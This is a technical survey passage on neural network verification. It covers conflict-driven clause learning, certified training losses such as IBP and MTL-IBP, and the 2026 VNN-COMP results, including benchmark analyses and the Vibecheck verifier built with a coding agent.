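### Learning from failed combinations

NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a method from Boolean satisfiability solvers. When the solver finds that a combination of choices is impossible, it records a clause, which is a rule that excludes the combination from the rest of the search. In the two-neuron example, a verifier that has closed the case with both neurons on can record that no counterexample has both $z_1$ and $z_2$ on, which is equivalent to the cut $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$.

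A rule is useful within one search only if it leaves out some of the choices on the path, because the search doesn't visit the same combination of choices twice. Suppose the verifier has fixed neurons 5, 9, 1 and 2, but the states of neurons 1 and 2 alone rule out a counterexample. A rule about just those two also applies on branches where neurons 5 and 9 have other states. If the verifier later fixes neuron 1 in the same state, it can set neuron 2 to the opposite state without a split.

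Such long rules can still help with a later query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves them when a user runs a series of related queries on one network, commonly to find the largest radius at which an image is robust. If a combination of signs contains no counterexample at radius 0.1, it contains none at 0.05 either, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. The rules therefore remain valid when the radius shrinks, but not when it grows.

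Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, using a satisfiability solver to check each subproblem against the saved rules. It made the verifier up to 1.9 times as fast on series of related queries, but it does not speed up a query with no predecessors.

### Searching from both sides

A failed proof still gives a bound on how bad the output could be, and the gap between that bound and the worst output found by an attack shows how uncertain the true worst case is. At the root of the two-neuron example, the proof method gives an upper bound of 3, and the input $(1,0)$ produces an output of 2, so the true maximum lies between 2 and 3.

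Projected gradient descent is fast but often stops at an input far from the worst one. For a more careful search, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) writes the input to each unstable ReLU as $z = p - q$, with $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$. At least one of $p$ and $q$ must then be zero, so $p$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly. A nonlinear solver looks for the input with the smallest margin under these conditions. It may miss the global minimum, but, apart from numerical error, any solution it returns is a real input to the network.

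On 100 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.03, the margins from this search were on average within 0.003 of the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for projected gradient descent. The network was weak, with 57% accuracy, and the search was much slower than projected gradient descent, which took about 0.002 seconds.

E-Globe combines this search with β-CROWN bounds and stops when the lower and upper bounds on the minimum margin are within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the bounds are $-0.004$ and $0.003$, it stops without deciding whether the property holds. Li and colleagues therefore classify it as incomplete. They report that it is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as mixed-integer programming, depending on $\varepsilon$. They also use the signs of the neurons at the worst input found so far to choose splits. This raised the lower bound faster than FSB did, but they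 tested it on only one image.

### What a timeout means

A complete algorithm is guaranteed to settle every query only if it has unlimited time. With a deadline, it can end without an answer. A timeout is not evidence that the property is false or that it is nearly true. The algorithm might settle the same query with a faster computer, a better choice of splits or another minute. VNN-COMP gives a timeout no points, the same as an answer of "unknown".

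Running times vary widely between properties. On the three CIFAR-10 networks that Wang and colleagues tested, β-CROWN solved over 90% of the properties within 10 seconds, but on one of them 3% were still unsolved after an hour. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on a benchmark with 100 image classes. The properties that Clip-and-Verify proved took 8 seconds on average, against a limit of 100 seconds. It proved 131 properties, out of at most 168 that could be true.

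A longer time limit may help only a little, because the tree can grow exponentially. If every open path needs one more split, the number of leaves doubles, so doubling the time limit allows about one extra level. At its rate in the 2021 experiment, β-CROWN would process about six million subproblems in an hour, but a full tree over 22 neurons has more than eight million. Proofs for networks with hundreds of unstable neurons are possible only because most paths close long before the verifier has split every neuron.

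A search that runs out of time still gives a valid bound, which is the worst bound among its leaves and open subproblems. If the verifier stops after the first split in the two-neuron example, it has bounds of 2 and 3, so the overall bound is still 3 even though half of the tree is closed.

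## Networks trained to be easy to verify

A verifier can prove much more about one network than about another with the same architecture, depending on how each was trained. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) compared pairs of networks with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN-7. One network in each pair had adversarial training, on images altered by an attack, and the other had certified training, which also uses bounds like those a verifier computes.

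The table gives three figures for each network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly when AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, alters the images. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the network locally robust. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

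| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

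The verifier used branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image. It covered only the first 500 test images, which is why the last certified figure is slightly higher than the figure under attack. In the first row, the attacks failed on 73% of the images, but the verifier proved only 1.2% robust. Adversarial training does not always lead to such a low certified figure. At the same radius, BICCOS proved about half of the images robust on CNN-B-Adv, which has a different design.

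Networks trained only on unaltered images have a more basic problem, because many of the properties to be verified are false. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained CNN-7 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to copy the outputs of an adversarially trained network. At radius 8/255, the resulting network had a standard accuracy of 81.32% but an accuracy under attack of only 0.52%, and its certified accuracy cannot be higher than its accuracy under attack. At radius 2/255, this upper limit was 30.72%. Training on labels alone is unlikely to do better.

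### Training on a worst-case loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For an image $x$ of class $c$, classifiers usually use

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-(f_c(x) - f_j(x))}\Bigr),$$

which is close to zero when the right class beats every rival by a wide margin. To make a network robust, training should instead reduce the largest loss anywhere in the region around $x$. Computing that exactly is as hard as verification, so developers use either an attack, which can underestimate it, or bounds, which can overestimate it. If IBP proves that the margin over class $j$ is at least $m_j$ throughout the region, the IBP loss is

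$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-m_j}\Bigr).$$

When the loss falls below $\log 2$, the sum is less than 1, so every $m_j$ is positive and IBP has proved the image robust. Gradient descent can lower the loss by widening the margins or by finding weights that keep the intervals narrow.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 3 at the original image and 2 at the worst input an attack can find, while IBP guarantees only a margin of at least $-1$. The ordinary loss is 0.05, the attack loss is 0.13 and the IBP loss is 1.31. The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the IBP loss.

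At the start of training the intervals are very wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary loss and moved gradually to the IBP loss, while increasing the radius from zero. Even so, the IBP loss penalises a network for loose bounds when its answers are in fact robust, which costs standard accuracy. Later methods try to reduce this penalty:

- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and back-substitutes only from the output. This makes the cost grow linearly with depth, where full CROWN's grows quadratically. During training it can shift gradually to the plain IBP loss.
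- SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the input it finds. The box has radius $\tau\varepsilon$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the full region. A smaller $\tau$ gives narrower intervals but ignores more of the region.
- MTL-IBP adds the attack loss and the IBP loss in fixed proportions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

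(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN.) With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss in the example is 0.25. CC-IBP, a similar method, mixes the margins before computing the loss. The mixed margin is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 1 = 1.7$, which gives a loss of 0.17. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proves that the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss for the same $\alpha$, provided the underlying loss is convex.

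The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that a network is robust. Certification remains sound because a sound verifier checks the full region after training, but these networks need a stronger verifier to certify them. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 network with the original MTL-IBP settings for radius 2/255. CROWN alone certified 50% of the images, while the published figure with branch and bound is 63%.

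### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds overestimate the worst-case loss by less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network at radius 0.3 with each of five relaxations, and certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. They measured a relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network across a range of radii.

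| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training | Loss changes continuously | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Low |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | High |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | High |

hBox treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, so its bounds are never looser than those from IBP. Any network that IBP can certify, hBox can certify too. With perfect training, hBox would therefore do at least as well. Its lower score means that gradient descent failed to find the good weights, and the last two columns of the table give the proposed reasons.

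Discontinuity comes from rules that switch abruptly. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and training adjusts $w$, has an input between $w-1$ and $w+1$. If $w$ is slightly below zero, CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. If $w$ is slightly above zero, CROWN switches to slope 1 and the bound becomes $w - 1$. At $w = -0.1$ the gradient of the bound is zero, so it gives no indication that raising $w$ by 0.2 will drop the bound from 0 to $-0.9$. The IBP bound stays at 0 throughout this change. In a large network, CROWN's bounds have many such jumps.

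Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope $u/(u-l)$ also depends on the weights, and each layer multiplies such fractions together, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with three ReLU layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the formula derived by Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 18 million on the degree. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

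The table fits this explanation only loosely. CROWN has both problems and DeepZ has one, yet they score almost the same. CROWN-IBP, which also has both problems, narrowly beat IBP on one of the other networks in the study. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding artificial jumps to IBP. They widened every interval by a fixed amount in one version, and by a smaller, abruptly varying amount in others. The fixed version, which is continuous, reached 80.0% certified accuracy. A version with very frequent jumps reached 57.0% on average, although its bounds were strictly tighter. A version with only a few jumps reached 81.8%, so some discontinuity can be worth accepting for tighter bounds. Attempts to repair the tight relaxations usually damaged another property, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

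Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the training procedure instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many small random changes to the weights. Averaging removes jumps in the loss and can remove shallow local minima. In one comparison, ordinary gradient descent gave 91.23% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly. The better of two smoothing methods gave 90.46% with IBP and 91.88% with DeepPoly. This reversal is good evidence that the difficulty lies in optimisation, although the gain over ordinary IBP training was under one percentage point. Too little noise leaves the bad minima in place, and too much flattens the loss. Tight bounds can also require too much memory. Jovanović and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train their CIFAR-10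 network with CROWN.

### The accuracy cost of a proof

Certified training makes networks easier to verify but lowers their standard accuracy. In De Palma's comparison, standard accuracy was lower than with adversarial training by 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, 23 points at 8/255, and 3.4 points on TinyImageNet.

The 60,000 robustness queries on which α,β-CROWN had a 5% timeout rate covered six networks trained with MTL-IBP. These networks are the source of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues give the results for each one:

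| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

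The timeouts matter most at radius 2/255. If every undecided property there were true, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though the certified accuracy that α,β-CROWN proved for it is 5.8 points lower. At 8/255 a better verifier would hardly help, because nearly all the correctly classified images that were not certified have counterexamples. Even if every undecided property were true, CNN-7's certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8%.

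Other results from 2026 improve the trade-off at small radii. Two of the newer methods use distillation, in which one network (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's last hidden layer differs from that of an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with one that trains the student to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the student's target margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.2, whereas the usual attack loss pushes the margin up without limit.

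The next table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs, and the first two rows use settings that Kaulen and colleagues found by automated tuning. For each radius, the last row shows the network with the highest certified accuracy in the table above.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
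| IBP, tuned | 69.18 / 55.99% | 50.98 / 35.35% | 32.12 / 21.60% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned | 79.87 / 64.54% | 54.18 / 35.27% | 39.75 / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43% | 55.18 / 35.05% | 43.86 / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 40.06 / 28.19% |
| VNN-COMP 2026 networks | 83.54 / 66.04% | 57.19 / 35.49% | 41.89 / 28.35% |

At 2/255, the VNN-COMP network has higher standard and certified accuracy than the others. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP certifies the most images and CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy. At 8/255, the newer methods have raised standard accuracy by a few points, but certified accuracy is almost the same as with plain IBP from 2018. Nearly all the certified accuracies at 8/255 differ by no more than half a point, which Kaulen and colleagues treat as noise. SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, has a higher certified accuracy of 40.39%,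 with 54.84% standard accuracy.

Part of the apparent progress since 2018 came from poorly tuned baselines. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the advantage of newer methods shrank considerably once the older ones had a fair training schedule and good settings. Most published figures are probably also too high, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every trade-off curve at 2/255 was worse.

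Each method can be tuned to trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, and the last gains in certified accuracy can require much larger losses in standard accuracy. Two SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained for perturbations of 2/255 had standard accuracies of 81.96% and 80.15%, and certified accuracies of 64.11% and 64.44%. The second network loses 1.8 points of standard accuracy for a gain of a third of a point in certified accuracy, which is within the noise. Reducing the IBP share of the loss can improve both measures at first. When Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ in AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose, and certified accuracy also rose before falling steeply.

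Longer time limits made little difference to these comparisons. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best compromises. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than spending more time on the last few images.

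## Network sizes and properties reached in the VNN-COMP competitions

Developers usually test a new verifier on networks they picked themselves, with hardware and time limits that differ from paper to paper. VNN-COMP runs all tools on the same queries under the same rules. Its results are therefore the best available record of what verifiers can do, though they depend heavily on how participants choose the queries.

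### How the competition works

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 200 images for the same classifier. A benchmark's proposer sets the time limits, which should total at most six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. Most limits are short, such as 30 seconds per instance on one image benchmark and 100 seconds on the residual networks, but tools had an average of 20 minutes per instance on VGG-16, the largest network.

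Each team picks one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU and fewer processors. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with an A10G GPU. The organisers run all the tools and extend the time limits to allow for each tool's start-up time.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" earn nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

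The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh the points for right ones. On the safeNLP benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of $9{,}630 - 12{,}900 = -3{,}270$ points. The organisers count a negative total as zero, so NeuralSAT scored zero on this benchmark.

All benchmarks have equal weight, so an answer can add more to the final score on a benchmark with fewer instances. Among the 24 benchmarks in the main ranking of 2026, the smallest had 12 instances and the largest, safeNLP, had 1,080, so an answer on the smallest could add 90 times as much as one on safeNLP. A tool can therefore solve more instances than another and still rank below it.

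### From 2020 to 2025

According to the VNN-COMP website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and was first held in 2020. Since 2021, all benchmarks have used standard file formats for networks and properties. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, counts 12 tools and 12 benchmarks in the 2022 competition, with half of the benchmarks testing the local robustness of image classifiers. The organisers later raised the penalty for wrong answers. In 2024 they split the benchmarks into a regular track, for those that at least half of the participants vote to include, and an extended track for the rest. In 2025 they dropped a bonus for speed. Seven tools completed that year's competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The benchmarks change from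 year to year, so the scores cannot show how much verifiers have improved. Ladner and colleagues propose adding benchmarks to measure this.

### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The table shows the results on the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Wrong answers include counterexamples that failed when the organisers checked them.

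| Tool | Main method | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1725.5 |
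| NNV | Star sets | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1055.5 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1000.5 |
| n2v | Star sets | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | Abstract bounds, branch and bound | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
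| SobolBox | Sampling and search | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | Intervals, input splitting | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

A star set is like a zonotope whose noise symbols must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It can represent each half of a split neuron exactly, but finding its range requires solving a linear program. SobolBox's claimed proofs are only search results. Agate's low score came mostly from a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

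α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, and solved every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve, all but ten came from six benchmarks of image classifiers, including 77 from vision transformers.

Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but scored lower than both because it entered only 11 benchmarks. Its average score on those was 91. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many kinds of network a tool can read.

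The extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances. α,β-CROWN received full points on all of them, although two other tools received points for the opposite answer on at least one instance. The results were 154 counterexamples and 91 proofs. One network in this track has about 1.2 million inputs, by far the most in the competition, and the tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties.

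### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers on the regular track. It scored higher than every other tool, including several that research groups had been developing for years, such as nnenum, also from Stony Brook, which solved 1,378.

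Vibecheck mostly combines known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope optimisation. The developers describe only its GPU solver for branch and bound as "maybe new". Bak also had long experience with verifiers, since he developed nnenum and is one of the competition's general chairs. Vibecheck therefore shows how quickly an expert with a coding agent can build a competitive verifier from published ideas, but not whether someone without this background could have done the same.

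More than half of the 65-point gap between the top two tools comes from the traffic sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Vibecheck scored higher on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances but got the other one wrong, which reduced its score to 440 points. Vibecheck solved 53 with no wrong answers and received 530.

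### How much splitting adds

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline for the other tools. It attacks the network with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN and finally α-CROWN. If none of these settles the query, it returns "unknown". It never splits a query, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack is usually enough to show that a property is false, but a single round of bounds often fails to prove a true one.

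These figures overstate the effect of splitting. SuperSimple solved nothing on eight benchmarks, in some cases perhaps for reasons unrelated to splitting, such as operations it could not handle. Seven other tools solved every instance of one of these benchmarks, which covers networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. On the other 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 34% as many proofs. It also ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN has other advantages, such as cutting planes. Although its pipeline is short, SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, all on SAT ReLU, the benchmark made from Boolean formulas.

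The gap between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN varies greatly between benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet residual networks, SuperSimple proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively. But the designers of these two benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so SuperSimple could prove a property there only if α-CROWN did better than CROWN. Kaulen also intended SuperSimple to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to reveal differences between modern tools, and the malware benchmark appears to be one.

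### Results by benchmark

The next table covers 14 of the regular benchmarks, starting with those that have the most inputs. For each, it gives the best result from a tool that uses sound methods and gave no wrong answers on that benchmark. "Same class" means local robustness of a classifier, and a dash means the competition report gives no reliable figure.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Violated | Solved |
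|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528, often with few varying | Same class | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Same class | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same class | 139 | 39 | 89% |
| YOLO | – | 8,112 | Object still detected | 66 | 0 | 92% |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same class after a camera movement | 93 | 6 | 99% |
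| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Challenging Certified Training | – | 3,072 or more | Same class | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| CORA | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | Same class | 25 | 127 | 84% |
| Collins (life of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800, often with few varying | Estimate stays within limits or changes in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 100% |
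| ACOPF (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Physical limits nearly respected | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Bounded error, or larger output for larger input | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Image shows the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | Controller stays close to a linear formula | 59 | 1 | 100% |
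| TLL (two-level lattice) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a given number | 20 | 12 | 100% |

Solved instances can be mostly counterexamples rather than proofs. On the CORA benchmark, the best tools solved 84% of the instances but found about five counterexamples for every proof. The benchmark's nine networks all have seven layers of 250 neurons, and some had only ordinary training. On the traffic-sign benchmark, every solved instance was a violation.

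**Residual networks.** A residual network, or ResNet, has connections that skip some layers and add their input to a later layer's output. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional and two fully connected layers, and is almost the same as ResNet-18, a standard design in computer vision. The TinyImageNet network has 17 convolutional layers. Verifying these networks is among the strongest results for robustness in the maximum norm, because they are fairly deep and thousands of input values can vary. However, their developers used CROWN bounds in training, which makes networks easier to verify.

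The tools differed more here than on most benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties, Vibecheck 125, NeuralSAT 104, NNV 93, Bright 89, PyRAT 88 and ACT 35. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck was slightly ahead of α,β-CROWN because it found one more counterexample.

**Object detection.** YOLO is a family of networks that find and label objects in an image. The version in VNN-COMP takes a 52 by 52 pixel image and divides it into a grid of 169 cells, with five candidate boxes per cell. The developers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used adversarial training. The property requires at least one of the 845 boxes to identify the right object with enough confidence. A network can satisfy this property and still report objects that aren't there. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66 of the 72 instances.

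**Power grids.** The ACOPF networks take the demand at each point in an electricity grid and predict how to run the grid. A second part of each network calculates how far the prediction would violate the grid's physical limits, such as the maximum flow through a line. This part uses sines, cosines and squares, so a verifier designed only for ReLUs cannot handle it. The verifier must prove that the violation stays below a threshold for all demands near one known case. α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties and found six counterexamples, leaving one of the 69 instances undecided. NeuralSAT proved 45 and PyRAT 34. The networks are small, but the results show that verifiers can compute precise bounds for functions other than ReLU.

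The traffic-sign benchmark uses binarised networks, which replace some or all of their weights and neuron outputs with $-1$ or $1$ to save memory and energy. It has three networks, with three images per network and five radii per image, making 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved any instance safe, and nine remained undecided.

These networks are hard for the usual methods because their neurons apply the sign function, which jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero. If a neuron's input can be slightly negative or slightly positive, its output can be either $-1$ or $1$, so a tiny uncertainty about the input becomes a large uncertainty about the output. The function is also flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero there and gives an ordinary attack no direction to follow. Still, weak verifiers are not the main reason for the lack of proofs,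 because counterexamples show that at least 80% of these properties are false.

### Why the number of parameters is misleading

α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances but only 88.5% of the TinyImageNet ResNet instances, even though VGG-16 has about 40 times as many parameters. The main reason is probably that the VGG-16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Vibecheck proved 16 of the VGG-16 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

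Suppose only one pixel can change. Each neuron in the first layer of VGG-16 takes a 3 by 3 patch of pixels as input, so a pixel that isn't on the border affects nine positions in that layer. The layer has 64 neurons at each position, so at most $9 \times 64 = 576$ of its roughly 3.2 million neurons can change. A verifier can treat the rest as constants. The affected area grows in later layers, but the query starts with far fewer unstable neurons than if every pixel could change.

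Parameter count is also a poor measure of how many neurons a network has. About 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters belong to a single fully connected layer with only 4,096 neurons. These parameters take up memory and slow each bound computation, but the size of the branch-and-bound search depends on the number of unstable neurons.

The TLL benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but only two inputs. Several tools solved all 32 instances, even though the region was the entire square from $-2$ to $2$ in both inputs. The networks are designed to compute many simple functions side by side, but are stored as ordinary fully connected networks in which many parameters are zero. SobolBox also received full points, probably because a good search over two inputs can cover the region densely enough to rarely miss a violation.

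The cGAN benchmark has networks with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. One input is the distance at which a car should appear in a generated image, and the other four control the car's surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. The image has thousands of pixels, all of which depend only on the five inputs.

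Even the listed number of inputs can be higher than the number that vary in a query. In the Collins benchmark, a network takes 400 to 800 sensor readings, but each robustness query varies only two to 16 of them. Another benchmark covers distorted images of handwritten digits. Its network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them hold a fixed image and only the other eight, which control the distortion, vary. Six tools solved all 72 instances.

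The size of the region also matters. In the MetaRoom benchmark, all 5,376 input values can vary, but only as much as they would if a camera moved about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 instances. These proofs give little assurance about a camera on a moving robot, which moves much farther.

### How the choice of instances affects the results

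The percentages do not show how often a verifier would succeed on a random query about the same network. The two ResNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, which makes the remaining set harder. They also exclude most images with known counterexamples, but the CIFAR-100 benchmark includes enough of these to make up about 18% of its instances, to catch verifiers that wrongly report proofs. For the ACOPF benchmark, the designers adjusted the regions and thresholds until a simple attack no longer found a violation.

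The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how much the choice of queries can change a verifier's success rate on the same networks. Its instances come from the 60,000 queries on which α,β-CROWN had a 5% timeout rate with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For each of the six networks, Kaulen selected two queries that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken between 10 and 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore made up 30% of the benchmark. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the instances with an average limit of six minutes, compared with 95% of the original queries.

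Participants may also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, including the ResNets, YOLO and the vision transformers. It proposed one of the seven with outside researchers. The benchmarks may therefore contain more of the kinds of network that α,β-CROWN already handles well. This doesn't invalidate the results, since all teams can see the networks in advance and vote on the benchmarks.

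König also points out that developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks before the competition. A typical user would run a verifier with its default settings and might not know how to improve them. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no such tuning, so its 2,637 solved instances may be closer to what a typical user could expect.

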